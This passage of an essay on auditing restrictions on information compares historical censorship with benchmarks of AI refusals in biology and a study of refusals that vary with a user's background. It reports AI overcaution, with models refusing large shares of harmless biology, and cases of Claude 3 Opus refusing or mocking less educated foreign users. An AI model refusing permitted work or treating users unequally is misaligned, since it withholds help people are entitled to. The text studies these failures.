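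- Mechanism. The government could not explain how a banner would change a child's sexual orientation, and had no scientific evidence that anything could.
- Gaps. Sexual exploitation threatens children whatever the sex of the abuser, and Russian criminal law already covered it. The government gave no reason why those laws were inadequate, or why children needed extra protection from one group.
- Effect. Objective information about sex and its risks helps to prevent disease, so the ban would probably damage the health it was supposed to protect.

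The court concluded that the laws violated freedom of expression and encouraged prejudice.

Russia's Constitutional Court had already conceded two of these points when it upheld the federal ban in 2014. It admitted that the effect on children "has not been proven beyond doubt", but thought that parliament could presume a threat. Nobody had said what evidence would rebut that presumption, so it had no limit. The court also admitted that the ban did not cover the promotion of immoral conduct between men and women, and saw no problem with that. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, and that December it extended the ban to audiences of any age. Protecting children, the original reason for the ban, no longer applied to most of what the law prohibited.

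### The human-rights test

International law has a standard procedure for this comparison. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information, and its third paragraph sets the conditions for restricting it. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains these conditions, which lawyers usually divide into four.

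1. **Legality.** The restriction must be in a public law, precise enough for people to know how to obey it. The law may not give officials unfettered discretion.
2. **Legitimate aim.** Only the aims listed in the treaty count: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. Officials may apply the restriction only for the purpose for which it was made.
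3. **Necessity.** The state has to identify the precise threat and show "a direct and immediate connection" between it and the expression. If the state could protect the same interest without restricting expression, the restriction fails.
4. **Proportionality.** The restriction must be capable of working, must be the least intrusive one that would work, and must not be out of proportion to the interest it protects.

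The treaty dates from 1966, so it could not have bound the Congress that passed the Comstock Act, but it is still a useful standard for judging the Act.

| | Comstock Act, before 1936 | Russia's blocking of news sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Legality** | Weak. The ban on contraceptives was clear, but nobody could be sure what "obscene" meant. | Weak. Prosecutors decided what counted as a call to an illegal protest, and no court had to agree first. |
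| **Legitimate aim** | Partly met. Protecting the young counts. Keeping contraception from married adults rested largely on one moral tradition, which the committee does not accept as a sufficient basis. | Doubtful. Public order counts, but silencing a site for criticising the government never does. |
| **Necessity** | Failed. A doctor's advice to an adult patient had no direct connection with harm to a child. | Failed. The authorities could have acted against particular posts. |
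| **Proportionality** | Failed. The Senate had a less intrusive draft with an exception for doctors, and patients paid for its removal with their health. | Failed. Readers lost whole news sites. The committee says that restrictions should generally target specific content. |

The European court reached much the same conclusion about the three news sites in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* in 2020, applying the similar test in the European Convention.

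The original 2012 categories match the stated harms better. A ban on child pornography passes the test easily, because making the material harms a child and no milder rule would be enough. The research on newspaper reports supports a ban on describing suicide methods, but not a ban on every page that mentions suicide. An auditor should therefore test each category of blocked material separately. Otherwise, the justification for the strongest category will seem to cover the whole list.

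### What a poor match suggests about motive

The human-rights test determines whether a restriction is justified. A poor match between the restriction and the stated harm can also be indirect evidence of why someone imposed it, but each kind of mismatch can have innocent explanations.

**Overinclusion**, or blocking harmless material along with the harmful, is the weakest evidence of a hidden motive. The restrictor may have wanted to block the harmless material all along, as Comstock did with contraceptives. More often, a broad rule is easier to apply. A customs officer can recognise a pessary much faster than he can find out whether a doctor will use it properly, and a filter can recognise the word "virus" more easily than a dangerous plan. To distinguish between these explanations, an auditor can check which harmless material is blocked. Crude filters make mistakes on all kinds of subjects,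 including mistakes that embarrass or inconvenience the company. If the mistakes are concentrated in criticism of the company or its customers, ease of enforcement doesn't explain them.

**Underinclusion** is better evidence, because someone who really fears a harm has a reason to care about all its sources. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to children. One problem was that the law didn't restrict equally violent books and cartoons, and the court thought such a gap raised doubts about whether the state was really pursuing its stated aim. Russia's ban on homosexual "propaganda" had a similar gap.

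The usual defence is that lawmakers may deal with a problem one step at a time, and American courts often accept it. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that stopped candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign money but let their committees ask, reasoning that a state can start with the most pressing part of a problem. An auditor can check this defence by asking whether the rule started with the worst source of the harm, and what the second step was. Russia went from child pornography to film piracy and then to political protest, whereas someone who feared for children's safety online might have gone on to grooming and then to the sale of children's data.

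**Ignoring a milder alternative** suggests that the restrictor wanted the extra reach, if the alternative would have worked and the restrictor knew about it. That knowledge is often hard to prove, but the 1873 draft already contained the exception for doctors. Congress was hurrying to finish its session, which could explain why the exception was removed. But Dennett and others asked Congress to change the law throughout the 1920s and it refused, so by then the restriction was deliberate, even if it had begun as a mistake.

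**Scope creep**, the gradual extension of a rule beyond its first purpose, needs the most care, because rules should expand as knowledge does. If biologists discover that a harmless-looking technique makes a virus more dangerous, a company should add it to the filter, since the original reason now covers that technique too. Extensions are more suspicious when each brings a new reason, especially one that would not have been enough to create the power in the first place. Few Russians would have welcomed a national blocking system built to stop calls for protest. But the system's later use for that purpose doesn't prove that the officials of 2012 planned it. They may have wanted to protect children and left a tool that their colleagues found convenient.

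An auditor can log the date of each change, what the rule newly blocked, the reason given at the time, and the evidence offered. For an AI assistant, the entries would come from archived usage policies, release notes, and the results of running the same test prompts on each new model. If the company blocks more and more topics without offering evidence, the auditor has good grounds to ask it for an explanation, but not yet to accuse it of lying.

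### How far the test can bind an AI company

The treaty binds states, so an AI user can't use Article 19 to make a company answer a question. General comment No. 34 adds that a state must protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, but only so far as the right can apply between private parties. American companies may also have their own free-speech rights over what their products produce, although the courts have not settled this for AI. But if a government orders or pressures a company to block a subject, the state is restricting expression through the company, and the full test applies to the state.

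Companies can adopt the test voluntarily. The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which are not legally binding, say businesses should respect human rights wherever they operate. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, already asks whether a removal met the requirements of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.

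For an AI assistant, the legality part of the test requires published rules specific enough for users to predict a refusal. "We block harmful content" would fail, and a rule against instructions for growing named pathogens would pass. Necessity and proportionality apply almost unchanged, and an assistant usually has a wider choice of milder measures than a censor, such as giving a partial answer and labelling it as partial. Auditors can even count how often a filter blocks harmless questions.

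The list of legitimate aims doesn't fit companies well. A state may restrict expression only for a few public purposes, but a company may reasonably build a homework tutor that discusses only homework, or decline to write erotica because it doesn't want that business. It needs no safety reason for either, but if it gives one, an auditor can check it. If an assistant refuses a fourteen-year-old's question about contraception and the company says it is protecting children, the company should be able to show how an accurate answer would hurt the child more than ignorance would, which Dennett's prosecutors never had to do.

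## Measuring how well AI refusals match the hazard in biology

To count an assistant's errors, an auditor needs some questions that the assistant should refuse if the safety reason is real, and others that it should answer. The share of hazardous questions that it answers measures underinclusion, and the share of harmless questions that it refuses measures overinclusion. Neither figure means much alone, because an assistant could refuse every hazardous question by refusing everything.

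Biology is a good subject for this test because answering a dangerous question and refusing a legitimate one can both do harm. A few answers might help someone make a pathogen, but most people who ask about viruses or proteins are students, patients, doctors or scientists.

### BioTIER

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, released a test called BioTIER in July 2026. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each one. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sets out who should get an answer in each of three tiers.

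| Tier | Questions | Who should get an answer | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | No ordinary user | Whether an engineered organism could cause a pandemic |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers only | General methods for engineering viruses |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone | Immunology, genetics, the history of bioweapons |

A model should therefore refuse 398 of the questions when a member of the public asks them. Of the 144 harmless questions, 60 are deliberately close to the boundary. They ask about risky subjects in a harmless way, such as how epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease. The other 84 cover ordinary biology.

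Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models every question ten times. They counted a block by the developer's filter as a refusal. When a model replied, three other AI models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A real answer with a warning attached still counted as an answer. General remarks on a neighbouring topic counted as a refusal, so the method detects many vague replies.

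Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the hazardous questions. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%.

Models that refused more of the hazardous questions also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, but a company can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points.

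Even the strictest models refused too little in one area. Most of the 52 models answered all twelve questions on one of the highest-risk themes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered six. Marshall and colleagues withheld the theme's name for safety, so an outsider can't judge how serious the gap is. But if the experts put the theme in the right tier, some very broad filters missed part of what they were built to stop.

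Marshall and colleagues argue that the strictest models err mostly on questions near the boundary, not on plainly harmless biology. Their figures largely support this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 near-boundary questions (38%) and 10 of the other 84 (12%). Still, 12% is a high error rate for ordinary biology, and the refusals included half the questions on protein engineering.

### Youden's J and the scores from autumn 2026

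Youden's J, a measure that statisticians devised for medical tests, combines the two error rates:

**J = refusal rate on questions the model should refuse − refusal rate on questions it should answer**

A model that refuses every hazardous question and answers every harmless one scores 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, whether it refuses all of them or none. A negative score means the model refuses harmless questions more often than hazardous ones.

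SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (12 November 2026) has the newest scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. Grok answered 97% to 99% of the harmless questions throughout, so the table uses 98%.

| Model and date | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 62.7% | 0.36 |
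| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 43.3% | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | about 2% | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | about 2% | 0.78 |

In one week, Claude went from answering 37.3% of harmless questions to answering 56.7%, while still refusing nearly every hazardous one. Grok got slightly worse over the month but still has a higher J than Claude.

On 29 October, under the earlier filter, Claude refused about 90 of the 144 harmless questions. Even if those included all 60 near-boundary questions, it must have refused about 30 of the 84 on ordinary biology. By 5 November, it was refusing about 62 of the 144, so the near-boundary questions alone could account for almost all of those refusals.

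*Asking open models about molecular biology*, a 2026 post on the researchers' blog bede.im, describes one of these refusals. In September Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, helps laboratories separate human cells from microbes in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, and so did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick judged the answers factually very accurate. One question can't establish an error rate, but this one shows the kind of clinical work a broad filter can interrupt.

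SecureBio traced the changes in both Claude and Grok to blocks by the companies' filters, not to the models themselves. A company can adjust a filter without releasing a new model, so an auditor should record the date of every score.

### RefusalBench and matched questions

BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, so a model that tended to refuse long, practical questions regardless of risk would look better at recognising danger than it is. A paired-prompt test avoids this problem by changing only one feature between prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to three versions of each question.

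Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 matched triples of questions about protein design. In one triple, the user wants to design a protein that will bind tightly to a human protein in one version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in another, and a bacterial toxin in the third. Fixed rules, based on official lists of dangerous organisms, determine whether each version is benign, borderline or dual-use. The researchers sent all 141 questions to 19 models, five times each.

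Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Ranking the models by these rates would mislead an auditor, as five of the models show. In this table, J is the refusal rate on dual-use questions minus the rate on benign ones.

| Model | All questions refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
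| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi refused the most, and it refused questions about human proteins almost as often as questions about toxins. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use question, so the extra refusals from the stricter Opus 4.7 were all on other questions, mostly about human proteins. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, did somewhat better, refusing 57% of the benign questions in the live table on Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* page, although two of the three AI judges had changed by then.

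The triples can also show what triggers a refusal. When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Claude models refused 84% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure. A filter that screened only for dangerous organisms would have treated these requests alike. This filter apparently also responded to the type of task, which is reasonable if designing something is riskier than describing it, though the human protein is harmless in either case.

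J also depends on which questions the auditor thinks a model should refuse. The dual-use questions describe legitimate research on dangerous targets. Weidener and colleagues wrote another 15 openly harmful questions with no defensive or medical purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use questions but 96% of the openly harmful ones, so its J is 0.13 when calculated with the dual-use questions and 0.92 with the openly harmful ones. The paper mainly uses the dual-use questions, while the company's live table uses the openly harmful ones. Anyone who quotes a J should say which questions were used to calculate it.

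### BioSecBench-Refusal and multi-step work

Scientists increasingly give AI agents whole projects, such as analysing a dataset and then planning an experiment. A refusal at any step can stop the work, so error rates for single questions may understate what users lose.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and invented 46 "red-team" tasks whose hazard becomes clear only when the agent analyses the data supplied with the request. They tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a software tool that runs it as an agent.

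The configurations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, which would give them a negative J. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly reacted to words such as "pathogen" and not to the biology. Filters also accounted for most of the refusals. For example, a filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

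The negative scores are not as bad as they look. Wintermute and colleagues made the red-team hazards hard to find, so a model that missed one may have failed at the science rather than followed a badly drawn rule. They also say that an ideal agent would not accept every routine task, since some of the published methods could be misused.

The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected about 15% to 20% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. This is weak evidence because the filters blocked so many requests that few judgements could be counted. If the result holds up, companies could better match refusals to the hazard by letting a model examine each request before a filter blocks it.

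### When a missed hazard costs more than a wrongful refusal

J gives the two errors equal weight. Answering one more of every hundred hazardous questions lowers an assistant's score as much as refusing one more of every hundred harmless ones. Few people would weight the two errors equally for questions about pathogens.

An auditor can instead give each wrongful refusal a weight of 1 and each missed hazard a larger weight. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each receive 100 hazardous and 100 harmless questions and behave as they did in early November. Claude would miss 1 hazard and refuse about 43 harmless questions, while Grok would miss 20 hazards and refuse 2 harmless questions.

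| Cost of one missed hazard | Total cost, Claude Opus 5.5 | Total cost, Grok 4.7 | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 22 | Grok |
| 10 | 53 | 202 | Claude |
| 1,000 | 1,043 | 20,002 | Claude |

The ranking reverses once a missed hazard counts as a little more than twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. On these figures, someone seriously worried about pathogens should prefer Claude despite its lower J.

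Anthropic deliberately designed its first biology filter for Claude Fable 5 to block almost all biology questions because misuse could be catastrophic, according to its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August but kept what it calls a safety margin, so the filter still blocks some questions that are very likely harmless. Blocked questions go to the less capable Claude Opus 5, which gives users a weaker answer instead of a flat refusal.

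If an AI assistant's refusals are a sensible safety margin, they should be most frequent near the hazard, and an auditor can check whether they are. In a test of Fable 5's filter, the pseudonymous researcher seconds0 found that it blocked all of the high-school biology questions and 73% of the virology questions. The test had only 120 questions in total, and the filter has probably changed since. But if it really did block high-school biology more often than virology, caution about pathogens doesn't explain the difference, and the filter was probably just crude.

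### How rare hazardous questions change the result

The comparison above assumed equal numbers of hazardous and harmless questions, but hazardous questions are much rarer in real use. If people ask 10 million biology questions and one in 100,000 is hazardous, the same invented share used earlier to weigh harm against loss, only 100 of them are hazardous.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
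| Hazardous questions answered | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless questions refused | 4.33 million | 200,000 |
| Harmless questions refused for each hazardous one stopped | about 43,700 | 2,500 |
| Total cost if a missed hazard costs 10 | 4.33 million | 200,000 |
| Total cost if a missed hazard costs 1,000 | 4.33 million | 220,000 |
| Total cost if a missed hazard costs 2 million | 6.33 million | 40.2 million |

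With this mix, Grok does better even when a missed hazard is counted as 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Claude stops 19 more hazardous questions but wrongly refuses about 4.1 million more harmless ones, so its stricter filter is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is more than about 217,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

In the epidemic case from the earlier example, one missed hazard costs $10 million and one wrongful refusal costs $5, a ratio of 2 million to one, so Claude's filter is better. If most textbooks contain the answer, the ratio drops to 20,000 to one and Grok's is better. Each filter can therefore be the better choice for some parts of biology, which is a good reason to ask a company for its error rates by subject.

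When hazardous questions are this rare, even an excellent filter would mostly refuse harmless ones. A filter that caught 99% of the hazardous questions and wrongly refused only 1% of the others would still refuse about 1,000 harmless questions for each hazardous one. So neither the dangerous requests a company's filter stopped nor the fact that most refused users were innocent is enough on its own to show whether the filter is justified.

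The invented mix probably makes Claude look worse than it is in real use. Near-boundary questions make up 42% of BioTIER's harmless set, but surely a much smaller share of what people ask. If most of Claude's remaining mistakes are on those questions, it wrongly refuses far fewer than 43% of its real users. Companies could replace the guess with a measurement by having experts review a random sample of blocked questions and publishing the results.

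### Who draws the tiers

All these calculations depend on someone's judgment of which questions are hazardous. BioTIER's middle tier includes a one-line question about isolating a virus from bat droppings, which a curious student might ask. Another item in that tier is a request for help explaining why a flagged research proposal is scientifically necessary. SecureBio would have an assistant refuse both requests when they come from the general public. The experts have reasons for this, but other biologists could reasonably disagree about which questions to refuse.

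The benchmarks disagree about how to class similar requests. RefusalBench classes a request to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin as dual-use, and its main J treats a refusal as a success. BioSecBench-Refusal classes a very similar request, for molecules that bind to a toxin from cobra venom, as routine because researchers do such work to develop antivenoms. Refusing both requests would therefore raise a model's score on RefusalBench and lower it on BioSecBench-Refusal. Weidener and colleagues concede that only independent experts could judge whether refusals near the boundary are warranted. Wintermute and colleagues argue that no benchmark can prescribe a single correct pattern of refusals, since an assistant open to everybody should meet a different standard from one that serves verified scientists.

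An auditor can deal with some of this disagreement by calculating scores separately for each tier. A combined score doesn't show whether a model that answers a fifth of BioTIER's hazardous questions is failing mostly in the middle tier, where SecureBio itself wants verified researchers to get answers, or in the highest tier, which would be much worse. It also helps to ask several biologists to classify the disputed questions without seeing the models' answers. If they split evenly on a question, a model's refusal to answer it is poor evidence of either good judgment or excessive caution.

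### Errors by the judges, and the interests of the makers

AI models graded most of the answers in these tests. BioTIER's three judges agreed about 96% of the time, but they could all make the same mistake. Even a few grading errors matter when a score is very high or very low. Grok wrongly refused about 3 of the 144 harmless questions, so misjudged answers could account for all of its wrongful refusals. Claude missed about 4 of the 398 hazardous questions. If the judges overlooked another four, its total penalty in the equal-numbers example, with a missed hazard weighted at 1,000, would roughly double.

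A simple count of refusals also hides partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few of RefusalBench's dual-use questions, but it fully answered only 16% of them and partially answered another 64%, usually with caveats. Those partial answers could contain most of a dangerous method or nothing useful, and nobody has yet checked which. BioTIER has a similar limit because it records whether a model gave the requested information, but not whether that information was correct.

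The makers of the tests also have interests. SecureBio works to prevent biological catastrophes, so it may take a broad view of what is hazardous, and several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the questions or the analysis and did not review the paper. According to its published principles, SecureBio also uses its list of hazardous questions to help decide what to leave out of its reports on AI models. Its view of what is hazardous therefore affects both the models' scores and how much the public can learn about the models.

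The other two benchmarks come from companies with a practical interest in fewer refusals. Applied Scientific Intelligence tests models as components of automated protein design, where one refusal can stop the whole process. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, who helped lead BioSecBench-Refusal, on using the leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration". This interest might influence which tasks the makers consider routine, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

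Despite these opposite interests, all three tests found that Claude models refuse an unusually large amount of legitimate biology. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any one test. Anthropic has admitted much the same about Fable 5.

Outsiders can check only some of the questions. RefusalBench publishes its 141 main questions but withholds the 15 openly harmful ones. BioSecBench-Refusal publishes two of its 107 tasks, and SecureBio gives BioTIER to developers and researchers who apply for it. Secrecy is easy to justify for hazardous questions and harder to justify for harmless ones, although publishing the harmless ones would let developers train their models to pass the test. SecureBio could retire and publish some of its harmless questions each year.

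### Overinclusion does not reveal a motive

If an assistant refuses 43% of the harmless questions in a fair test, its rule is clearly overinclusive. The company may still be justified in keeping the rule, but it can't say every refusal stopped something dangerous.

The figure doesn't show why the company accepted this trade-off. Claude's score is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it fears catastrophic misuse and is still refining its filter, but it is equally consistent with the company mainly fearing headlines about a bioweapon. A high J wouldn't prove good faith either, because a company interested only in its reputation would also try to avoid both giving dangerous answers and angering biologists.

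None of the three benchmarks was built to detect self-serving refusals. Their questions vary in how hazardous they are, but not in how awkward they are for the developer. To look for self-serving refusals, an auditor would have to add pairs of equally harmless questions, such as one about a reported failure of Anthropic's biology filter and the same question about xAI's. If Claude refused only the question about Anthropic, biosecurity would not explain the difference.

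## Who is refused? Unequal access to the same knowledge

The biology benchmarks ask every question as the same anonymous user, so they can't show whether an assistant would answer a professor but refuse a farm worker. To test this, an auditor has to keep the question the same and change the person asking. If the answer changes too, the company needs to explain why the same facts are more dangerous in one person's hands than in another's.

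Giving people unequal access to the same knowledge can sometimes be justified. Children and people in a suicidal crisis may face risks that others don't, and a hospital laboratory has a better reason than most strangers to ask how to culture a virus. But rulers and courts have also restricted what people could read based on their rank, sex and wealth, and said they were preventing harm.

### The English Bible, by rank

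Henry VIII had an English Bible published, but later regretted how people read it. In an act of 1543, which Rhode Island College's *Documents on the changing status of the English Vernacular, 1500-1540* reprints in part, Parliament complained that many of his subjects, especially "of the lower sorte", had picked up "naughty and erroneous" opinions from it and begun quarrelling. Parliament restricted who could read the book rather than withdrawing it. An extract in the Alexander S. Lawson Archive shows the finer distinctions it drew between readers.

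| Reader | What the act allowed |
|---|---|
| Nobleman or gentleman with a household | Reading it to his family, or having a servant read it to them |
| Merchant with a household | Reading it privately |
| Noblewoman or gentlewoman | Reading it alone, but not to others |
| Other women, craftsmen, apprentices, lower servants, farmers and labourers | Nothing, on pain of a month in prison |

A servant could apparently read a chapter aloud on his master's orders but go to prison for reading it to himself. Parliament evidently feared what people would conclude when they read without supervision, a harm that comes through persuasion rather than technical means.

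Even someone who shared that fear should have doubted that rank was a good guide to the danger, because unorthodox reading had reached the king's own household. Catherine Parr, who married Henry two months after the act became law, studied scripture with her ladies and listened to evangelical sermons, according to Spartacus Educational's *The Act for the Advancement of the True Religion*. Parliament repealed the act in 1547, after Henry's death.

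### Hicklin and the price of a book

The obscenity test that American judges borrowed for Comstock cases also depended on the reader. It came from an 1868 English case, *The Queen v. Hicklin*, about an anti-Catholic pamphlet on what priests asked women in confession. Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether a text tended to corrupt people "whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and who were likely to get hold of it. American judges usually imagined a young reader. English courts also worried about workers and women, as the historian Hilliard explains in *Is It a Book That You Would Even Wish Your Wife*.

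The test depended partly on who was likely to see a book, so its price mattered. Workers would seldom come across books they couldn't afford, which gave the authorities less reason to ban expensive ones. Hilliard (2013) writes in *Lady Chatterley’s Lover and the politics of “variable obscenity”* that in the late nineteenth century, publishers risked prosecution for selling cheap translations of salacious French novels, while officials could ignore lavish editions. But a high price could not keep a book from a gentleman's wife while leaving it available to him.

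Historians call this practice variable obscenity. The legal handbooks for police and magistrates did not explain it. Publishers, police officers and lawyers learned it at work, so an auditor who read only the written law would have missed it. The practice outlasted the beliefs behind it. Once all adults could vote, a politician could hardly say that women or workers lacked judgement, but prosecutors still implied it in court.

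The practice collapsed in 1960, when the state prosecuted Penguin Books over *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel about an aristocrat's affair with her husband's gamekeeper. Penguin planned to sell the full text for 3s 6d, at a time when a skilled worker earned about £12 a week. The prosecutor, Mervyn Griffith-Jones, asked the jurors whether they would want "your wife or your servants" to read it. Some of them laughed. The jury included three women, and the pool it was drawn from included a dock labourer, a butcher and a dress machinist.

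Gerald Gardiner, defending Penguin, attacked the idea that publishers could sell "a special edition at five or ten guineas" but not one that poorer people could buy. Those prices were thirty to sixty times Penguin's. His instructing solicitor had also noticed that price no longer limited very well who could read a book, since many teenagers could buy a hardback or borrow one from a library. The jury acquitted Penguin.

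The people who made and enforced these rules could read the texts themselves. Griffith-Jones had to study the novel to prosecute it, and presumably did not think it had depraved him. The legislators who banned teaching enslaved people to read were in the same position. An auditor can ask whether the people who made a rule would accept it for themselves. If they consider the knowledge safe for them to have, they need evidence that it is less safe for others. The 1960 prosecution seems to have offered little such evidence, since its only two witnesses were a detective and a man from the Board of Trade.

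### Changing only the user

AI companies don't publish rules against answering servants. But an assistant can still treat users differently, and a paired-prompt test can reveal it.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each question and compared the answers with those given without a biography. The biographies differed in the user's education, English proficiency and country. An AI model wrote some of them, and the researchers adapted others from real doctoral students' web pages, changing the names and institutions. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. All the questions were multiple choice, and a reply that chose none of the options counted as a refusal.

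The three models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's small Llama 3. In one part of the study, the researchers wrote closely matched biographies that differed in education and country. This table gives the share of science questions each model got right.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| Educated American | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
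| Less educated American | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Educated Iranian | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Less educated Iranian | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

With these four biographies, GPT-4 hardly changed, while Claude did slightly worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian. Llama did much worse with all four, even the educated American's. With another set of biographies, GPT-4 lost two or three points for less educated users. Llama lost 12 to 15 points for less educated users but did no worse than usual for educated ones, so education seems to matter, though something else in the first set probably lowered its scores too. Even changing a man's name to a woman's lowered Claude's accuracy on TruthfulQA by about two points on average among educated users.

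Claude's refusals, averaged over both sets of questions, show the same pattern.

| | Educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
| **American** | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| **Foreign** | 3.8% | 10.9% |

Without a biography, Claude refused 3.6%. GPT-4 and Llama did not refuse any of these groups more often than they refused a user with no biography.

The extra refusals appeared when the user was both less educated and not American. An auditor who compared only Americans with different levels of education, or only educated people from different countries, would have found nothing. Auditors should still change one feature at a time in a paired-prompt test, but they have to repeat the test from several starting biographies. About 200 questions per biography would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Claude's.

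### What Claude withheld, and how it refused

Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for educated users. Some replies imitated broken English, and one began "Well shucks". An earlier draft (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) quoted a refusal in which Claude told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", and that it did not want to guess and mislead them. Claude gave other users the right answer to the same question.

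That is roughly Lipkin's defence of doctors who withheld the truth, except that here it protected a villager from a multiple-choice science question.

Claude also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on particular subjects, including nuclear power, weapons, drugs, anatomy, women's health, Judaism and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear of misuse might explain the first three, but it does not explain anatomy. And if misuse were the concern, an educated Iranian should have been at least as worrying as an uneducated one, yet Claude refused educated foreigners about as often as it refused anyone else.

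The experiment has several weaknesses. Few people introduce themselves to an assistant with a paragraph about their schooling, and the invented biographies were close to caricature. When Claude answered in broken English, it may have been playing the character in the biography rather than addressing a user. That would still be a failure to answer, but it would not mean Claude had decided the user couldn't handle the information. The paper's foreign, less educated group also consisted of non-native speakers, so the refusal table can't separate the effect of country from that of poor English.

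All three models date from 2024 and have been replaced several times since, so the results can't be reliably applied to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor should run the same test on the model in question, preferably with biographies taken from real users. The test should also cover assistants that store personal details between chats, as ChatGPT's memory feature does, because a user may have supplied a biography months ago without realizing it.

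### How a gap can arise by accident

Iranian farmers could get worse science answers without anyone at Anthropic having decided that they should. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest several ways training could produce that result, though they did not test them.

The people who rate answers during training may know little about a subject and prefer answers that agree with what they already believe, so a model can learn that less knowledgeable people prefer less accurate answers. Native English speakers also tend to regard non-native speakers as less intelligent and competent, and training text probably contains that prejudice. Training may also reward a model for withholding an answer that might mislead someone. A model that has learned both the prejudice and the withholding could withhold mostly from people who sound as if they won't understand.

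Such a gap has no hidden reason behind it, so it is not a pretext. It is passed on by habit, as variable obscenity was by policemen and lawyers. The lack of a hidden reason doesn't help the person who is refused, and a company that learns about the gap becomes responsible for leaving it there. An auditor won't find the gap by searching the published policy for a discriminatory rule, and has to measure the answers instead.

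### Sorting users on purpose

Companies also sort users openly, through tiered access. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme shows how this works in practice.

Defenders and attackers often need the same information. A security team may want working code that exploits a known flaw so it can check its own systems, and a criminal may want the same code. OpenAI published what amounts to a paired-prompt test of its GPT-5.5 model using such a request. The model wrote the code for a verified user, but when an ordinary user asked, the system flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for the flaw.

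According to Enterprise AI World, OpenAI described the programme as a way of getting these abilities "placed in the right hands". In May 2026, corporate security teams, independent researchers who look for flaws in return for rewards, verified researchers and some government agencies had access. Digital Today reported that this included thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above the standard one. OpenAI lists what each tier gets.

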